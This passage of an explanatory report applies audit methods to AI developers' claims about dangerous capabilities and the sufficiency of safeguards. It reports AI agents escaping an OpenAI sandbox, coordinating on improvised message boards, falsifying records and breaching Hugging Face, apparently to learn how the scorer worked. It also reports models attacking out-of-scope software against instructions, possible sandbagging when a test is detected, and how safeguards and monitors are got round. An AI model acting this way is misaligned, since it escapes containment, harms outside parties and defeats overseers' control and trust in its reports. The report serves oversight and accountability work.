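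The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval also includes no effect, although they estimated about an 85% probability of some benefit. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

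These results are weaker than one would expect from written biology tests, on some of which leading models had outperformed experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer that relied only on written tests could therefore overstate the practical danger. It could also understate the danger if it elicited the model's abilities poorly, or if the model detected the test and underperformed. A reviewer should not assume that these errors cancel out.

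The trial is more independent of developers than their own tests are, but it is not completely independent. The Frontier Model Forum was one of its two named funders, and one of the senior authors also works at METR. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on parts of the design, although the funders had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, which made it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

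The trial's age is a greater limitation. It ran from June to August 2025 with the models available then, so using it to judge a model from late 2026 would be like predicting failures of the manufacturer's new part from repairs to the old one. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never gave it an image to analyse. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings on AI state their assumptions and the conditions under which they remain valid, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For this trial, the conditions would include the models tested and the users' skill.

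## Applying the procedures to judgments that AI safeguards are sufficient

When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, its developer can still justify using or releasing it by arguing that safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that block such requests, monitoring for misuse, and sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems during testing.

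Auditors' separation of inherent risk from control risk suits this judgment well. Testers can measure inherent risk, the harm the model could do if nothing stopped it, by switching the safeguards off, and control risk, the risk that the safeguards will fail, by attacking them. A reviewer needs both kinds of test, because a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests may be good enough for a weak model but not for a strong one.

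### Testing a model with its safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on September 28, 2026. It ran the model in a simulated security test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and recorded whether the model attacked software outside the test's scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what was in scope.

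The 29.2% measures inherent risk. It does not show how often the released product would complete such an attack, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block this behaviour. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

The rise from 6.3% still matters to anyone judging the safeguards. If they stop 99% of these attacks, about 6 runs in 10,000 would end in a completed attack with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 29 with Astra. The safeguards would have to stop about 99.8% to bring Astra's figure back down to 6. A reviewer who approved them for the older model therefore cannot carry that approval over to the new one. OpenAI also accepted that Astra needed more protection. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards both during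 development and before release.

A later AISI test used a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test left out the developer's controls and some of the simulated company's. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. The company had no security staff to respond to the attack, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

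### Testing the safeguards

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the weaknesses with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A reviewer who tested each protection separately could have approved them all, much as an auditor could approve two assumptions that are immaterial alone but material together.

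AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A few extra hours would probably deter a casual user more than a determined attacker.

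For Astra, OpenAI retested methods that had defeated earlier safeguards and ran its own new automated attacks. Retesting shows whether earlier fixes still work. It is much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried, and a reviewer would want some of the new attacks to come from people OpenAI did not choose.

### The assumptions in a sufficiency claim

A claim that safeguards are sufficient against misuse depends on at least four assumptions:

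| Assumption | Evidence a reviewer could ask for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who will attempt misuse | Records of banned accounts, past criminal cases | The most skilled people may be the least likely to appear in the records |
| How often they will try | Counts of blocked requests | The counts omit attempts that nobody detected |
| What share of attempts gets through | Tests by outside attackers | Real attackers may have more time and money than the testers |
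| What share of those could then cause harm | Trials with people, such as the one Hong and colleagues ran with laboratory beginners | Beginners cannot stand in for experts, and results for old models go out of date |

Suppose a developer expects 10,000 attempts a year to misuse its model for serious attacks. It estimates that between 0.5% and 5% will get through its safeguards, and that 1% to 10% of those will come from people able to carry out the attack. The number of harmful successes would then be between:

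10,000 × 0.5% × 1% = 0.5 a year

10,000 × 5% × 10% = 50 a year

The high figure is a hundred times the low one because the estimate multiplies two quantities that each have a tenfold range. By comparison, the top of the auditor's range for the warranty provision was only about a third higher than the bottom.

When a range is this wide, the choice of midpoint can decide whether the safeguards pass, even though the evidence is the same. The point halfway between 0.5 and 50 harmful successes a year is about 25. Multiplying the middle of each input range, 2.75% and 5.5%, gives about 15. A developer could also choose 5, which is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one. If its safety policy allows no more than 10 harmful successes a year, the safeguards pass with a midpoint of 5 and fail with 15 or 25.

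The threshold rule for capability judgments avoids this problem. The reviewer accepts the claim only if the whole supported range is within the limit, and this range extends to 50. The developer therefore has to lower the top of the range, and better evidence about the low end would make no difference. If the developer could show that at most 1% of attempts get through, the highest figure would fall to 10,000 × 1% × 10% = 10, which just meets the limit.

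To rule out a success rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. If the true rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of getting that result. Sixty attempts without a success rule out only a rate above about 5% at the same confidence. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers. Three hundred variations on one method are closer to a single test. OpenAI similarly cautioned, in a September 2026 revision to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

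Even the low figure, one harmful success every two years, may be too high. That rate might be tolerable for a stolen password but not for an engineered epidemic. The developer has to say what kind of harm its limit covers before anyone can judge whether the safeguards meet it.

### When the factors are not independent

The multiplication works only if the last percentage describes the people who get through. A developer may instead estimate it from everyone who tries. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 attempts get through and 5% of all attempts come from people able to cause harm. Both figures are within the developer's ranges, and multiplying them gives 10 harmful successes.

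But skilled people may be better at both defeating safeguards and using what they obtain. If 20% of their 500 attempts get through, there are 100 harmful successes. If another 100 of the remaining 9,500 attempts get through without leading to harm, the overall rate is still 2%. The true figure is then ten times the developer's estimate and twice the top of its range, even though neither average has changed. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the safeguards work best against the most dangerous requests.

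Attempts to bypass safeguards can also depend on each other. Once somebody publishes a method that works, many others can use it until the developer blocks it, so most of a year's harm could occur in a single week.

If two layered filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if both miss the same requests. A reviewer should therefore ask for a test of the complete system before accepting a figure the developer got by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

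### The Hugging Face incident as evidence from later events

Auditors can check an estimate against events after the year-end, and reviewers can likewise check a judgment about safeguards against later incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox to contain the agents (copies of a model that act through software tools). Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

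The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several earlier points at which staff had learned of a problem:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
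| July 5–6 | After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service; OpenAI took it offline and made fixes |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| July 8–9 | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet through a different weakness |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found the connection to Hugging Face and began containment |

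When OpenAI resumed work on July 7, it in effect judged its containment sufficient. Agents reached the internet again within two days. An auditor would ask what OpenAI knew or could reasonably have found out on July 7, and would not treat the later outcome as proof that the judgment was unreasonable.

In OpenAI's favour, it had closed the known gaps, and nobody had yet discovered the weakness the agents used next. However, agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, so OpenAI had reason to expect them to look for another route. Its responders had also known about a message board since June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of its existence or significance in time. Under the auditor's test, management could reasonably have obtained information that its staff already had. The decisions of June 27 and July 7 are therefore easier to criticise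 than the failure to predict a particular software flaw.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter and describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The incident is evidence about how OpenAI decides that its containment is good enough, much as the three warranty shortfalls were evidence about how management set its provisions. It is weaker evidence about the company's public products, because the agents ran without the safeguards included in the customer versions.

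Measuring inherent risk can itself be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during an AISI test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. A developer or institute that turns off some protections for a test needs others to contain the test.

### Safeguards that the developer has promised

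After an incident, a developer's case for sufficiency often includes protections that do not fully exist yet. OpenAI's August report has sections headed "Changes made", but the items in them range from finished work to plans:

| Safeguard | Status in August 2026 | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the compromised service from the test environment | Done | Whether agents can reach any other shared service |
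| Run high-risk code in virtual machines, separate from the underlying computer | Required | Any exceptions, and whether attacks from inside fail |
| Monitor the reasoning of models connected to tools | Expanding, with full coverage as a goal | Which work the monitoring still misses |
| End evaluations when nobody answers an alert | In development | The budget, the deadline and who is responsible |

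The PCAOB's intent-and-ability test suits the last two rows. The past record would count against relying on a promise here, since the fixes of July 5 and 6 had failed to contain the agents by July 9. Written plans and funding would count in favour of relying on it. Ability includes having someone with the authority to act available when needed. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A reviewer would want to know who can do this overnight, and whether anyone has done it when the pause delayed an important training run.

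A safeguard in development cannot support a claim that protection is sufficient today, just as the manufacturer could not assume a 4% failure rate for units it had not yet repaired. The developer could limit its use of the model until the safeguard works.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. Testing the monitor on the same incident is like testing a warranty model on the repairs used to build it. An unannounced trial with unfamiliar behaviour would be more convincing. The trial should also test the response to an alert, because on June 27 the alert worked and the evaluation continued anyway.

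### Internal audit at a developer

A company's internal auditors could run such trials regularly. They examine its governance, risk management and controls, and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audit work at an AI developer into three levels. Model-level audits cover dangerous abilities and the reliability of classifiers. System-level audits cover access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits cover who decides on a release, who can overrule them and how concerns reach the board.

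Most outside assurance so far has concerned specific technical claims about models and security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that it extended to company-wide governance, and noted that it mostly left out the risks of using models internally before release. The Hugging Face incident arose in these largely unexamined areas. An audit of the model alone could have shown that it was good at hacking, but not that an on-call responder would let the evaluation continue or that senior leaders would not learn about the message board.

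An internal auditor could test those controls much as a financial auditor tests records. The auditor would take a sample of alerts and check what responders did, how quickly, and whom they told. Because this test would miss incidents that never caused an alert, the auditor would also look for forbidden behaviour in the raw logs and check whether an alert followed. The auditor could also trace a few release decisions back to the evidence, and ask whether anyone on the review committee had ever delayed a model's release.

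How often reviewers should repeat the work depends on the level they are examining. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because attack methods and models keep changing, while governance arrangements change less often. They also consider a team in which a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists. Employees can see secrets a developer would not share with outsiders, but their independence is more open to doubt.

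The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a reason to consider such a function. It has signatories assign responsibility for assessing whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories decide who does the assessment, so a company could meet this part of the code without a separate internal audit team.

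### What an outside reviewer could check

A reviewer's work is easier when a developer sets out its reasoning as a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In May 2025, AISI published an example for safeguards against misuse. A safety case could state each percentage in the misuse calculation with its evidence, so that a reviewer could challenge each one separately.

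OpenAI's August report is a different kind of document, an explanation of a failure with a plan to prevent another. But outsiders also investigated the incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The terms of the investigation allowed some audit steps and ruled out others:

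| Audit step | What METR could do | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the data is complete | Trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them; its records covered agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board | Events before June 26 and after July 13 |
| Test whether the data is accurate | Search for records that agents had falsified, which it found in about 7% of transcripts, all on a small scale | Whether any agent had hidden its actions more successfully |
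| Question staff | Speak in some depth with nine researchers | Independent confirmation of everything they said |
| Repeat the work | Use GPT-5.6 Sol | The main model in the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Test the safeguards | Nothing, because they were outside the scope | Whether they work |
| Examine promised changes | Nothing, for the same reason | Whether OpenAI can and will complete them |

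The completeness test is a good example of audit practice. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much broader set. That set was too large for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents. The agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while.

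The two accounts also differ on the agents' motive, which affects the remedy. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would leave the main motive for the attack in place. An auditor would have to resolve this disagreement before accepting a safeguard that depended on either explanation.

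METR took no payment, although it used free computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR acknowledged that some of its drafting choices were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its conclusions. It has since called for outside experts to have broader access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That would let reviewers repeat more of a developer's work, but judging whether its safeguards are sufficient would also require permission to attack them.

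## Looking for bias across an AI developer's judgments

The manufacturer's auditor could spot a pattern because it could compare each recorded amount with the best-supported amount, and all four differences raised profit. A developer's risk judgments are often yes-or-no decisions, with no agreed best answer to compare them with. Before looking for bias, a reviewer has to build a record of what the developer decided and what else it could have decided at the time.

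| Entry in the record | The manufacturer's failure rate | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | What share of units will fail? | Does the model reach the High level in cybersecurity? |
| Date | Year-end | February 5, 2026 |
| Evidence then available | Past rate of 4.8%, a redesigned part | No definitive proof that it does, no way to rule it out |
| Alternatives open | Keep 4.8% | "Does not reach High", as for the model before it |
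| Choice | 4% | Treat it as High |
| Commercial effect of choosing otherwise | Profit falls by $240,000 | Fewer restrictions on customers |

The last row shows which answer would have suited the company. For the manufacturer, a lower provision always raises this year's profit. A developer's interest varies, because a high risk rating may inconvenience a few customers of one product but stop the release of another. Most of the entries can come from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

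### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent system card* explains that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to take precautions. OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5 and explained it in nearly the same words.

The test scores alone do not explain the change. According to *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, yet OpenAI argued for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. The agent could use a computer terminal and would reach more users than its predecessor, and OpenAI listed both as new risks. A reviewer would ask whether these risks explain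 the biology rating. If they don't, the earlier judgment about o3 may have been too lenient.

The cybersecurity ratings raise a similar question. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High but expected models to cross that threshold soon. It said the same of GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it switched to High because it could not rule that level out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex system card*. "Does not reach" and "cannot rule out" are different tests, so a reviewer would ask whether OpenAI could have ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex. If not, the criterion may have changed along with the model.

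Outside testing does not settle this. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on single hacking tasks but completed none of the longer scenarios in one benchmark. The record should also keep to the system card's wording. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first model that "hits" High, which suggests a finding, but OpenAI had chosen the High classification as a precaution.

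These ratings run against OpenAI's short-term commercial interest, though they may have cost it little. Under the High rating, OpenAI sends suspicious traffic to a less capable model, and its *Cyber Safety* predicts that this will affect a very small portion of traffic.

The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra put more sales at risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company limited access to the strongest cyber tools and warned that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. A company that slanted its ratings to maximise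 immediate sales would have little reason to do this. However, a Critical rating also advertises a powerful model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the rating.

A record of only these four ratings would leave out gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI judged to be below High using thresholds METR could not see. That judgment may be correct, but a High rating could have stopped OpenAI from publishing the model's weights, so it mattered more commercially than the rating of GPT-5.3-Codex.

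### Anthropic's "not crossed" findings

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. One of them, CB-2, concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers help with known weapons.

Between May and September 2026, Anthropic found that at least five models did not cross CB-2: Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 (with its more restricted version, Fable 5.1) and Opus 5.5. Such findings can require a lot of judgment, as the one for Opus 5 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports automated biology scores comparable to those of Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and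 no trials with people, reasoning that Opus 5 was not ahead of Mythos 5.

Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment to show that Opus 5 was behind Mythos 5. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings. One produced 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid the second protein, and the other produced no designs and gave no output for its last eight hours.

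The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, rejects this reasoning, arguing that no smart user would let the model waste eight hours without stepping in. The objection is reasonable because CB-2 is about what a well-resourced team could do, and such a team would supervise the work. Anthropic answers that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. A reviewer could ask for repeated runs in which an expert corrects the model.

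The commercial effect of the finding is not entirely clear. Opus 5 kept the same level of protections as Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 had stronger biological filters that blocked some legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Opus 5's customers avoided that inconvenience. In September, though, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did not cross CB-2 but gave it the expanded biological safeguards anyway, so the company gained much less from the favourable finding for that model.

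The findings may also simply be true. Anthropic held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. If all five models are below the threshold, an honest developer will reach the same finding each time. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make a finding of "not crossed" more likely. That would be an error in the method and could occur without any intent to mislead.

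### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, contributes to a catastrophe.

| Date in 2026 | Where the rating appears | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| July 24 | System card for Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 14 | Risk Report covering Anthropic's models together | Low |
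| September 1 | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| September 22 | System card for Opus 5.5 | Remains low |

The rating therefore changed between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it found in Opus 5.5. An auditor would accept that as a new fact and then check when staff learned of the incidents. If they already knew on July 24, the rating for Opus 5 should have reflected the incidents, but if they learned later, that would explain the three-week gap.

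The same Risk Report contained another unwelcome correction. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company therefore revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known weapons. Auditors look at how management responds to errors, and publishing an error that makes past ratings look too favourable is evidence against deliberate bias. The correction also shows that the earlier rating depended on a control that was not fully working.

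### When the criteria change

When management changes its method for making an estimate, it needs to justify the change with new facts, and the auditor can ask what the old method would have produced. Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in the system card for Opus 4.8 and called this a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the new wording raised the threshold, so a model that falls short of it might still have reached the old one. The contents of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* list another update to the threshold. A reviewer could settle much of the argument by applying each version to the same test results. If every version gives "not crossed", the rewording did not affect the finding.

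Anthropic has also changed its evidence on whether models could automate AI research. It used to rely on a set of research tasks, and a model that failed them clearly lacked the ability. Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two, so the tasks can no longer show that a model lacks it, which is a good reason to drop them. Anthropic now depends mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, along with internal measures of research speed that it publishes only in part for competitive reasons. This evidence is harder to check, but outside testing helps, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own.

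The largest change was in version 3.0 of the RSP itself, which took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the commercial reason in its title. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the policy also puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. Anthropic has said that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that the exact answer matters less once the protections are in place.

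Critics saw a loss of discipline, and Transformer headlined its coverage "The end of voluntary pauses". A pledge that lapses when rivals are close does little to restrain a company in a close race, and the company itself judges how close the race is. In a review of Opus 4.6, released the same month, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that the system for making such decisions had "broken down", because a survey of employees had replaced formal tests.

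Rivals' progress is new information about the downsides of pausing. It could explain why a company changes what it does after an alarming finding, but it has no bearing on how dangerous a model is and could not justify a lower risk rating. Dropping the pledge may even have reduced the pressure to give favourable ratings, since an unfavourable one is now less likely to halt development, but it also gives the public less protection when a rating is unfavourable. Anthropic has sometimes gone further than its policy requires. According to *Section 1* of the same summary, it kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber abilities, although the RSP did not require this.

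### How much the pattern can prove

Five "not crossed" findings in a row may be weaker evidence of bias than the manufacturer's four profit-raising gaps, even though the run is longer. The four gaps would occur by chance one time in 16 if each was equally likely to raise or lower profit. There is no reason to assume that "crossed" and "not crossed" are equally likely, because the threshold may be far above every model tested.

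Suppose all five models are below CB-2. A neutral but cautious developer might still decline to rule out a crossing 5% of the time, so it would report five "not crossed" findings about 77% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself five times). A developer that always gives the convenient answer would report those five findings every time. A reviewer who started with a 20% suspicion of bias should therefore raise it only to about 24%.

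Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the findings as independent. Anthropic judged Opus 5 by comparison with Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 by comparison with Mythos 5.1. If the judgment on Mythos 5 was wrong, the one on Opus 5 probably was too. OpenAI's precautionary ratings are also linked, since its rating for GPT-5 followed the reasoning for ChatGPT Agent.

The manufacturer eventually learns how many units failed, but a developer may never learn whether a rating was right. If nobody uses a High-rated model to cause harm, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous enough. If someone misuses a model rated "not crossed", investigators may not discover which model helped. Misalignment ratings are somewhat easier to check because developers can observe incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, and Anthropic changed its rating when it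 had that kind of evidence.

### What a developer could log in advance

Most of the open questions above concern what a company knew, and when. A developer could answer them later if it logged the following before each decision:

- the exact wording of the criterion, with the result under the old wording whenever it changes
- the evidence to hand, including unfinished tests and incidents still under investigation
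- each decision-maker's probability that the model is over the threshold, written down before they discuss it
- the test result that would have changed the decision
- the expected cost of the stricter choice in delays, lost customers and blocked requests.

The log should cover models the company never releases, such as the internal "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed in August. Otherwise a reviewer would see only the judgments that led to a product.

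It could also include forecasts that resolve within weeks, which would partly make up for the shortage of outcomes. Staff might predict whether outside testers will get past a new filter within 30 days, or whether an independent laboratory will reproduce a low score. If they are 90% confident in each of ten favourable forecasts and only six come true, the result is hard to attribute to bad luck. If 90% were the right level of confidence and the forecasts were independent, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time. Good short-term forecasts would not prove that the company is right about catastrophes, but a reviewer could use a run of overly optimistic ones to identify which assumptions to challenge.

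The log is useful only if nobody can rewrite it, so the developer could deposit a dated copy with an outside body. OpenAI could do this with the "pre-registered thresholds" that it did not show METR, and keep them confidential until a later review. Some published documents already preserve their history. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card, and when it updated some alignment tests in September, it noted the change and added the new results in an appendix. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR published both its original review and an updated one written in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded about the version it first received.

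## Where the comparison with financial auditing fails

Even with a complete log of a developer's decisions, an outside reviewer would lack several advantages that the manufacturer's auditor has. The auditor can judge the warranty provision by accounting rules, compare it with thousands of past repairs, and insist on seeing the records. Better institutions could give AI reviewers some of these advantages, but not all.

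### No agreed meaning of "reasonable"

Auditors judge whether an estimate is reasonable against the financial reporting framework, but no agreed framework covers a model's abilities or sets how much risk a developer may accept. Two reviewers could agree on every test result for GPT-5.6 Sol and still disagree about whether OpenAI should release it.

However, accountants already give opinions on many subjects besides accounts, using ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that this standard would suit AI too, though his company, BABL AI, has an interest because it sells AI audits. Under ISAE 3000, an independent practitioner uses evidence to judge a claim against criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim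 "our safeguards are strong" is too vague to audit, but a practitioner could audit a claim that outside testers get past the safeguards in at most 1% of attempts, if the criteria also defined the testers' skill, time and tools.

The practitioner gives either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion on the claim. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement.

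The European Union has already used this approach for algorithms. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, audit firms could answer questions about process, such as whether a platform had documented its systems, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because few criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

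### What the sustainability standard adds

Sustainability reports are a closer precedent, because companies use them to make claims about the distant future. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) covers both estimates and forward-looking information, such as a target for cutting emissions. It applies to reporting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

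| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Check that management applied them properly | The same |
| Method | Check that it is appropriate and consistent, and that any changes are justified | Check this when testing management's process, along with the data and assumptions |
| Further work | Consider whether anything else is necessary | Do at least one of three things: test management's process, develop an independent amount or range, or use events up to the date of the report |

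Financial auditors use the same three options as in the last cell, and their rules on ranges, possible bias and insufficient evidence are also much the same.

ACCA and CA ANZ's *A case study* (2026), a guide from two accountancy bodies, applies these rules to an invented company with a net zero target. Assurance covers how the company prepared and disclosed the target, but does not mean the company will reach it. The practitioner's report has a separate section for any significant limitations of this kind.

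The same company estimates the emissions from its electricity in two ways. Average figures for the local grid give 1.25 million tonnes, while data from its own suppliers give 0.20 million. The first figure is about six times the second, about the same ratio as METR's 71 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. But climate reporting rules require companies to publish the grid-based figure with details of the other method, so readers know what they are comparing. A framework for AI could similarly specify how to treat cheating runs.

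Before they accept the work, practitioners also have to check that the criteria are suitable and available to the report's users. OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss-120b would probably fail this check, since even METR could not see them.

Standard-setters could resolve most disputes about measurement, but the acceptable level of risk is a political decision that adopting these standards would leave open. A developer could write lax criteria, follow them exactly and receive a clean conclusion. The practitioner could reject biased or incomplete criteria, but that test does not determine whether ten harmful successes a year are too many. In financial accounts, materiality depends on what would change the decisions of investors, who chose to put their money at risk. An epidemic, however, could kill people who had never used an AI model, and neither the developer nor its reviewer has the authority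 to accept that risk for them.

### Too few outcomes to learn from

The manufacturer has 200,000 units under warranty. If each had an independent 4% chance of failing, luck alone would rarely move the overall rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, or $30,000 in repairs. The auditor mainly worries that the new part has changed the underlying rate, and whether it has will be clear after a few years of repairs.

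Severe AI harms are too rare or too new for reviewers to test risk estimates against outcomes. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the same every year and three years pass without one. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 63%. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out a risk above about 26%, and it would take roughly 300 to rule out anything above 1%. Reviewers also have no market price to compare with a developer's estimate, whereas auditors often have one for a bond.

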